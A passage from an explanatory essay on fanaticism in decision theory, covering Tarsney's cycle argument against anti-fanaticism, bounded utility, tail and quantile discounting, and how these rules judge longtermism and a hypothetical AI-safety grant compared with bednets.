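Tarsney formulates General Anti-Fanaticism to cover both kinds of choice. An improvement here is a change that makes any outcome better, such as giving someone an extra year of happy life. General Anti-Fanaticism holds that, for some improvement and some positive probability p, one always prefers the sure improvement to moving a probability of p or less from a worse outcome to a better one. This applies however far apart the two outcomes are, and however likely the better one already is. The anti-fanaticism of the usual examples is the special case in which the better outcome would otherwise have no chance of occurring. A parallel principle covers losses.

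### The cycle

General Anti-Fanaticism and three modest assumptions together lead to a contradiction. Suppose General Anti-Fanaticism holds for some improvement when p is 1/4, and there are four equally likely states. Each number below is how many times the improvement has been applied to some starting outcome. A higher number means a better outcome, but 6 need not be twice as good as 3.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
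|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds one improvement in every state and then takes five away in a single state. P1 and P2 can both be reached from a baseline of 1, 1, 6, 6. Improving every outcome gives P2. Raising the second state from 1 to 6 gives P1, and this moves a probability of 1/4 from the worse outcome to the better one. By the principle, the anti-fanatic must therefore prefer P2 to P1. By the same reasoning, they must prefer P1 to P0, P3 to P2 and P4 to P3. But P0 gives 5 for certain and P4 gives only 4, so they must also prefer P0 to P4, which makes their preferences cyclic.

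The proof works for any threshold. If p is one in a million, a million states and a million steps are enough.

One of the argument's assumptions is that there is no best outcome. This requires only that things can always be made at least slightly better, for instance by adding a pleasant experience to someone's life, so value could still be bounded. Tarsney mentions two views that deny this assumption. An extreme negative utilitarian might think that happiness counts for nothing, and therefore that an empty world is as good as any could be. Leibniz thought that the actual world is the best possible. Neither view offers an attractive defence of anti-fanaticism.

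Minimal dominance is the assumption that one must prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain. It is far weaker than stochastic dominance, and Tarsney knows of nobody who denies it.

The remaining assumption is acyclicity, which means that if someone prefers each prospect in a series to the one before, they do not prefer the first to the last. It is weaker than transitivity, and people who violate it are vulnerable to a simple money pump. Tarsney suggests that giving it up is less objectionable if the cycles are very long. If an anti-fanatic ignores only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, their shortest cycle could be 10¹⁵ steps long, and exploiting them at one trade per second would take more than 30 million years. But the length of a cycle affects only how easily someone could exploit it, and does not explain how a series of improvements can end in something plainly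 worse.

Tarsney compares the proof with the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument against the principle that giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of people an extra minute each. If a million people follow this principle in turn, each giving a different person a year instead of giving everyone a minute, everyone gains one year. Had they all chosen the minutes, everyone would have gained nearly two. A defender of the principle could pick other benefits and deny that the small ones ever add up to the large one. Anti-fanatics have no similar reply, because enough small shifts in probability always add up to certainty.

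### How the existing rules fare

A theory that maximizes expected utility cannot produce cycles, because it ranks prospects by a single number. Bounded utility therefore violates General Anti-Fanaticism if better outcomes always have higher utility and no outcome is best.

The utility function n/(n + 1,000,000) from earlier shows how this happens. If the alternative is no lives at all, it favours 1,000 lives for certain over a one-in-ten-billion chance of a trillion. The preference reverses if a trillion lives are almost certain to exist anyway, with one chance in ten billion that there will be none. Adding 1,000 lives whatever happens then raises expected utility by only about 10⁻¹³, because utility is almost certain to be near its ceiling already. Removing the risk that there will be no lives raises it by about 10⁻¹⁰, roughly a thousand times as much. Expected value theory would favour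 the 1,000 lives, because removing the risk saves only 100 lives in expectation. Here, a theory meant to prevent fanaticism gives more weight to a tiny shift in probability than expected value theory does.

A larger sure benefit would not help, because however large it is, some good outcomes are already so close to the ceiling that it adds almost nothing to them. Making utility flat above some point, such as a trillion long and happy lives, would come close to satisfying General Anti-Fanaticism. But anyone with this utility function must be indifferent between a trillion such lives for certain and two trillion for certain, which violates minimal dominance. Tarsney finds the view implausible, though he suggests that people who already accept that further benefits can add vanishingly little utility might also accept that they add none.

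Tail discounting fails for a simpler reason. When the better outcome already has an even chance, it lies well outside the tails, so a small increase in its probability counts in full. In Barrett's example, a charity would save 1,000 lives for certain, while speculative research has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. A tail discounter prefers the charity. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever the donor does, a tail discounter with a threshold below 1 percent prefers the research, even though the research is no more likely to make the difference than before.

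Tarsney describes a rule, quantile discounting, that does satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism. It compares two prospects percentile by percentile, the worst outcomes of one with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on. If one prospect has better outcomes over only a small enough range of percentiles, and the other has better outcomes over a large enough range, the rule ranks the second higher, however much better the first one's outcomes are in its range. In the choice with the nearly even chance, the option that raises the probability of the prize has better outcomes over only two millionths of the range, so the rule ranks the sure gain higher.

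With a threshold of 1/4, this rule produces the cycle in the table above. P0 is ahead of P1 only in the lowest quarter, P1 is ahead of P2 only in the second quarter, and so on down to P4, but P0 is ahead of P4 everywhere.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, had already concluded that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those of expected utility theory or to cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context does not help. Tarsney's proof extends the problem to every theory of choice under risk, including those that ignore no probabilities.

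The cycles can be as short as three steps. Kosonen gives an example for a rule that compares options in pairs and ignores states with a probability below 2 percent. A charity saves two lives and leaves the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. A safety project cuts the risk to 3 percent, and a mixed project cuts it to 4 percent and saves one life. Under this rule, the safety project is better than the charity because the 2-point difference in risk is large enough to count. But the charity is better than the mixed project, and the mixed project is better than the safety project, because the rule ignores the 1-point differences in risk and compares only the lives saved. Comparing all three at once removes the cycle, but it makes the charity the best option even though the safety project would be better if only those two were available.

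Barrett's own proposal, difference-making discounting, applies tail discounting to the difference each option makes compared with what would happen otherwise. This gives the intended answer about the speculative research whatever the baseline is. It ranks options consistently as long as the baseline stays the same, but each trade changes the baseline. In Barrett's example, based on Cibinel's work, the threshold is 5 percent. Someone who is sure of $1,000,000 accepts an extra $50 in return for a 5 percent risk of losing the million, then accepts another $50 for another 5 percent risk. But they would then pay to undo both trades together, because a 10 percent risk is above the threshold.

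A lower threshold does not prevent this. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the same two trades create the same three-step cycle if the prize is worth more than $50 quadrillion. Quantile discounters face the same problem if they use expected value whenever a difference in probability is above the threshold. To avoid short cycles, anti-fanatics would have to deny that a difference in probability of two, three or even a thousand times the threshold could outweigh the same number of bonuses, no matter how large the prize. Tarsney's cycles of 10¹⁵ steps are therefore a best case for anti-fanatics.

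Barrett's paper came out a month after Tarsney's article and does not discuss its proof. Barrett argues that money pumps are no reason to prefer fanaticism, because fanatics face worse ones. In coin games like those of the previous section, fanatics would pay any finite amount, not just a small fee, to play again. Barrett's view also has to give up stochastic dominance in some cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether people should care about the difference they make or about how things turn out.

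### From anti-fanaticism to permissivism

The proof does not show that fanaticism is true. To get a positive conclusion from it, Tarsney has to strengthen acyclicity to transitivity and add completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them. Given these assumptions, since P4 is worse than P0, at least one step down the table must lead to a worse prospect. At that step the person prefers moving a probability of 1/4 to the better outcome over a sure improvement. With enough states, the same is true for any improvement and any probability, however small.

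This is much weaker than fanaticism, because it implies only that the small shift is better for some baseline and some pair of outcomes. Fanaticism concerns any sure good and any probability, including choices in which the prize would otherwise have no chance. Bounded utility satisfies all the assumptions of the stronger argument and still rejects fanaticism in those choices, so fanaticism does not follow from them. Completeness is also controversial, and Tarsney is inclined to reject it.

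Without completeness, a person can avoid the cycle by having no settled preference between a sure improvement and a small shift in probability. Tarsney suggests that they start with only the preference for P0 over P4 and treat each choice they make as a new preference. They can trade P0 for P1, P1 for P2, and P2 for P3. These choices commit them to ranking P3 at least as high as P0, which they already prefer to P4, so they refuse to trade P3 for P4.

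Tarsney recommends this form of permissivism to people who find fanaticism counterintuitive. It does not permit both fanatical and fully anti-fanatical preferences, because permitting someone to satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism would permit the cycle. A permissivist can still behave like an anti-fanatic for a long time, choosing sure improvements until earlier choices rule out the next one. Tarsney says that doing this for as long as possible might be unreasonable, but is not obviously irrational.

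The policy prevents a certain loss but not a very likely one. Someone who stops at P3 has exchanged a sure 5 for a 1/4 chance of 8 and a 3/4 chance of 3. With a million states, someone who took the safe option at every step would end up having exchanged a sure good for a one-in-a-million chance of a far better outcome and an almost certain loss. They could avoid this by stopping earlier, but the policy doesn't require them to.

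Tarsney's case for permissivism over fanaticism also rests entirely on how counterintuitive fanaticism is. He does not try to answer the arguments for fanaticism from Wilkinson and others, so someone convinced by those arguments could accept his whole proof and remain a fanatic.

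## What the dispute means for longtermism and AI risk

Much of the recent interest in fanaticism comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Nick Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* contains a much-quoted calculation in its favor. Bostrom estimates that a civilization spread across space could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If that estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, the expected number of future lives is still 10⁵⁰. Lowering the risk of losing that future by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰, therefore saves 10³⁰ lives in expectation. (The article gives 10²⁰, an error that readers worked out in the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation*.) By this reasoning, a donor should pass up saving a billion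 people for certain to change the odds of survival by an undetectable amount.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They compare saving 1,000 people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but they grant that saving the 1,000 seems at least permissible. They reply that rejecting fanaticism leads to timidity, with the drawbacks Beckstead and Thomas describe, and that the probabilities in the case for longtermism may not be small enough for the objection to matter. Whether they are small enough depends on which probabilities one means.

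### Three different probabilities

People who object to AI-risk work on anti-fanatical grounds often call it a Pascal's mugging. In Kosonen's telling of the original story, a stranger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for a little money. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can always raise the offer until its expected value exceeds the price. Work on AI risk supposedly has the same structure, since it means spending real money on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

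The charge of fanaticism can refer to the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, the probability that one grant or career makes the difference, or the probability that the future will be astronomically large if humanity survives. These probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

Of the probabilities at issue, the probability of a catastrophe least resembles the tiny one in Pascal's mugging. Greaves and MacAskill cite a literature review and a survey of conference participants in which estimates of near-term extinction risk range from around 1 to 50 percent. The survey, from 2008, had only 19 respondents, and their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. These figures cover all causes of extinction and are too old and too informal to settle how dangerous AI is. But even the lowest estimate is 100 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Someone who wants to ignore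 AI catastrophe as too improbable has to argue that its probability is below that threshold, which is a disagreement about AI, not decision theory.

The probability that one grant makes the difference is far smaller, and estimates of it vary enormously. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives a deliberately low estimate. It assumes that if humanity devoted all its labor for the next thousand years to survival, it could raise the chance of surviving that long by at least 1 percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total. If every hour helps equally, $1 million lowers the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney also cites a 2017 estimate by Todd that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by 1 percentage point, which implies 10⁻⁷ per million dollars. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for AI is a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion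 of careful spending averts a catastrophe, or 10⁻⁸ per million dollars if the effect is proportional.

How large the future might be is a separate question. Thornley, in *Summary*, reports one of Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious calculations. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of surviving on Earth for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ if we allow for settling space or creating digital minds. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations have inflated the value of reducing existential risk.

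A high probability of catastrophe can also make a vast future less likely, because if the risk stays high every century, humanity will probably not last long enough to reach that future, even if it survives this century. In a model on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. At a constant risk of 20 percent, removing this century's risk entirely is worth only five times as much as a single century. People who think the danger is great now and the future could be astronomically large therefore need a reason to expect the danger to fall.

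### A hypothetical grant

The case for an AI safety grant need not depend on a vast future. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 10 percent and that a $1 million grant lowers it by one in ten million. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the grant saves 800 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. Thornley cites 2020 figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which imply that the best charities working on near-term problems save a life for about $4,000, or about 250 lives for $1 million. If extinction would kill those 250 people too, the 10 percent risk lowers the expected number to 225.

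The table compares the grant with spending the same money on bednets at that price. It uses the thresholds and utility function from earlier sections where possible, and it assumes that what happens elsewhere in the universe is known.

| Rule | Threshold or scale | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | None | Grant | 800 expected lives against 225 |
| Bounded utility, counting lives the donor saves | n/(n + 1,000,000) | Bednets | Expected utility of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ against 10⁻⁷ |
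| Bounded utility, counting everyone alive | n/(n + 1,000,000) | Grant | A gain of about 10⁻⁷ against less than 10⁻¹¹ |
| Ignoring improbable states | 1 in 10,000 | Bednets | The grant prevents extinction in a state with probability 10⁻⁷ |
| Ignoring improbable outcomes | 1 in 10,000 | Grant | Extinction and survival are both far above the threshold |
| Tail discounting | 1 percent at each end | Grant | The change in risk lies outside the tails |
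| Quantile discounting | One in a million | Bednets | The grant is ahead over only a ten-millionth of the range |

So rejecting fanaticism does not settle whether to fund the grant. Expected utility theory with a ceiling on utility, applied to everyone alive, favors funding it even more strongly than expected value does, for the same reason as in the earlier example with a trillion lives. Bounded utility counts against the grant only if the donor cares about how many lives they save themselves rather than how many people there are.

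Tail discounting favors the grant because a 10 percent risk of extinction occupies the worst tenth of the possibilities, and the rule ignores only the worst hundredth. If the risk were 0.5 percent, extinction would lie entirely in the ignored left tail, and the same reduction of one in ten million would matter only as a tiebreaker. Tail discounters therefore have more reason to fund AI safety if they already think AI is dangerous. Under expected value theory, only the size of the reduction matters.

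Whether a rule that ignores improbable states favors the grant depends on how the grant works. Tarsney notes in a footnote that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of causing one. Suppose the grant has a 0.10001 percent chance of preventing extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of causing it. The net reduction is still one in ten million, but both probabilities are well above Buffon's threshold, so the rule counts both states and favors the grant. It is hard to see why a donor should prefer this grant to one that reduces the risk by the same amount and has no chance of causing extinction.

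The grant's advantage over bednets also depends on my hypothetical figure for how much it achieves, which matches Todd's estimate.

At Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, the grant would save 80 present people in expectation, at $12,500 each, which is worse than bednets. At Tarsney's low figure, it would cost more than $6 billion per life. If we count only present people, the grant has to lower the risk by at least about 1 in 36 million to be better than bednets. Below that, the case for it has to include future people.

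### One donor or many

Greaves and MacAskill think the fanaticism objection is weaker for societies than for individuals. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or seat belt to reduce that risk. A society that spends $1 billion for a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe is acting on a probability ten times higher.

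A single donor has a much smaller effect. If spending $10 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 and the effect is proportional, a $10,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 100 billion. Greaves and MacAskill give one in ten billion, which would be right for a total of $1 billion. They concede that few ordinary decisions depend on such small probabilities. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive may reduce the risk of death by about one in a billion, but they doubt that this is why people do it. They are inclined to trust intuitions about what society should do and to distrust intuitions about very low probabilities.

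Ignoring small probabilities creates a problem because the rule can favor one option for each individual and another for the group. Suppose 10,000 donors each consider the $1 million grant, and the effects add up. Together they could lower the risk of extinction from 10 to 9.9 percent, saving 8 million people in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets would save 2.25 million. A donor who ignores states of the world with a probability below 1 in 10,000 will choose bednets. If they all do this, the group funds bednets, even though the same rule applied to the group as a whole would favor reducing extinction risk.

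Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities need not defeat longtermism, and discusses "each-we dilemmas", in which people who each act on their own reasons do worse as a group. One response is collective difference-making, where people consider the difference they make together with others. The probability of an existential catastrophe this century is not negligible, and neither is the probability that a large collective effort would prevent one, so people who reason this way can discount small probabilities and still give weight to the far future.

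This response does not make every long shot acceptable, since gambles like Dyson's Wager remain hopeless even for humanity as a whole. But discounters then need to say which people belong to the group. A donor might belong with everyone who funds AI safety, everyone who works on extinction risks or everyone who gives to charity, and each group has a different probability of making a difference. According to an estimate that Thornley cites, detecting the remaining large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion and lower the risk of extinction within a century by 1 in 300 billion. That reduction is below all of the historical thresholds even when detection is treated as a project for the whole world, but detection could count as part of a wider effort to prevent extinction.

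### How much depends on a vast future

A collective effort may have a good chance of changing the future even if the future is unlikely to be astronomically large. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives has a 1 percent chance of being right. The vast future then has a probability of 0.9 percent, so someone who ignores the best 1 percent of outcomes would leave it out. Someone who ignores only the best 1 in 10,000 would count almost all of it. The choice of threshold can therefore decide whether a tail discounter is a longtermist, even if it doesn't affect whether they fund AI safety for the sake of people alive today.

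Tarsney examines how much longtermism depends on such possibilities by comparing $1 million spent on reducing extinction risk with a near-term project worth 10,000 years of healthy life. In his simpler model, humanity never leaves the solar system and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year. The benefit of preventing extinction continues until some later event cancels it. Humanity might die out anyway, or, had it died out, another civilization might have taken its place. If the yearly rate of such events is r, the expected benefit is approximately

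p × v / r,

where p is the reduction in extinction risk and v is the value of each year. With p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, each further year that the benefit lasts adds only 0.00012 years of healthy life in expectation. It would have to last about 80 million years on average to match the near-term project. Tarsney regards this as extremely demanding.

In Tarsney's second model, humanity starts to settle other stars in a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so later years are worth far more. Reducing extinction risk is better than the near-term project if canceling events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks this is plausible but far from obvious.

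Nobody knows which model is right, so Tarsney assigns probabilities to both. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below 1 in 1,000, or the chance that canceling events happen no more than once in a million years below another 1 in 1,000. These two probabilities are enough to make reducing extinction risk at least 47 times better than the near-term project. He then adds a 1 in 100 chance that settlement proceeds at 80 percent of the speed of light, and a one-in-a-million chance that computers around each star support 10²⁵ happy lives at a time. With these additions, reducing extinction risk is at least 160 billion times better, but the chance that all four conditions hold is only 10⁻¹⁴.

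Expected value theory strongly favors the longtermist option, but possibly only because of very unlikely scenarios. Tarsney suggests that the option's advantage could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more optimistic figures, including a 10⁻⁷ reduction in risk for $1 million, the relevant probability might be 10⁻⁸ or more. One reviewer of his paper instead suggested probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the fastest settlement and the star-sized computers. Tarsney considers such low probabilities overconfident.

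Figures like 10⁻¹⁸ seem to combine the chance of making a difference with the chance of a vast future. That is the correct calculation for someone who cares about the difference they make. A tail discounter who cares about how things turn out would treat the two chances separately and ask only whether the vast future is probable enough to lie outside the right tail.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

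*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops Tarsney's theory that stochastic dominance is the only requirement for choice under risk, and his later paper *Expected Value, to a Point* (forthcoming in *Noûs*) covers the same subject. The theory limits fanaticism without ignoring any probabilities. Background uncertainty about value elsewhere can make a long shot dominate a sure thing, as in Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt. Without it, a long shot rarely does, and the theory seems too weak to guide anyone.

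In one of Tarsney's examples, a gamble has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Expected value theory favors the gamble over doing nothing if the chance of saving the two is above 25 percent. Suppose the agent is 95 percent confident that the value of everything else lies within a range worth 1,000 lives. The gamble then stochastically dominates doing nothing if the chance is above about 25.2 percent, which is nearly the same threshold. But if the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, expected value theory requires a chance of only 0.025 percent, while dominance requires about 0.3 percent, 12 times as much. The dominance theory gives people more freedom to refuse a gamble when its appeal comes from a small chance of a large prize.

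A long shot cannot dominate saving one life for certain if its probability is below a certain limit, however large its prize. That limit is roughly 1 divided by the width, in lives, of the range that has a 50 percent chance of containing the background value. Tarsney thinks this range is at least a billion lives wide, so the limit is probably no higher than 10⁻⁹. It may be much lower, because the universe extends far beyond what astronomers can observe and nobody knows how many beings it contains. At probabilities around 10⁻³⁰, he finds it more plausible that people are permitted to choose the sure thing.

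The limit rises with the number of lives one gives up. In the hypothetical choice between the grant and bednets, if the range is a billion lives wide and the background follows the Laplace distribution that Tarsney uses in his examples, the limit is between one and two in ten million. The grant's effect of one in ten million is just below the limit, so the donor may choose bednets. If the range is a trillion lives wide, the grant dominates, even counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Quantile discounting must then favor the grant too, because the grant is ahead at every percentile of total value in the universe. The table gives the opposite result only because it treats the rest of the universe as known.

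This argument doesn't apply to people who care only about the difference they make, because value in distant galaxies doesn't affect that difference. It also depends heavily on the numbers. If $1 million lowers the risk by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the range would have to be nearly 10¹⁶ lives wide for the grant to dominate bednets. Tarsney thinks background uncertainty is probably great enough to require people to prioritize extinction risk whenever doing so maximizes expected value. But he calls such cases borderline, because other reasonable estimates of the probabilities could reverse the conclusion.
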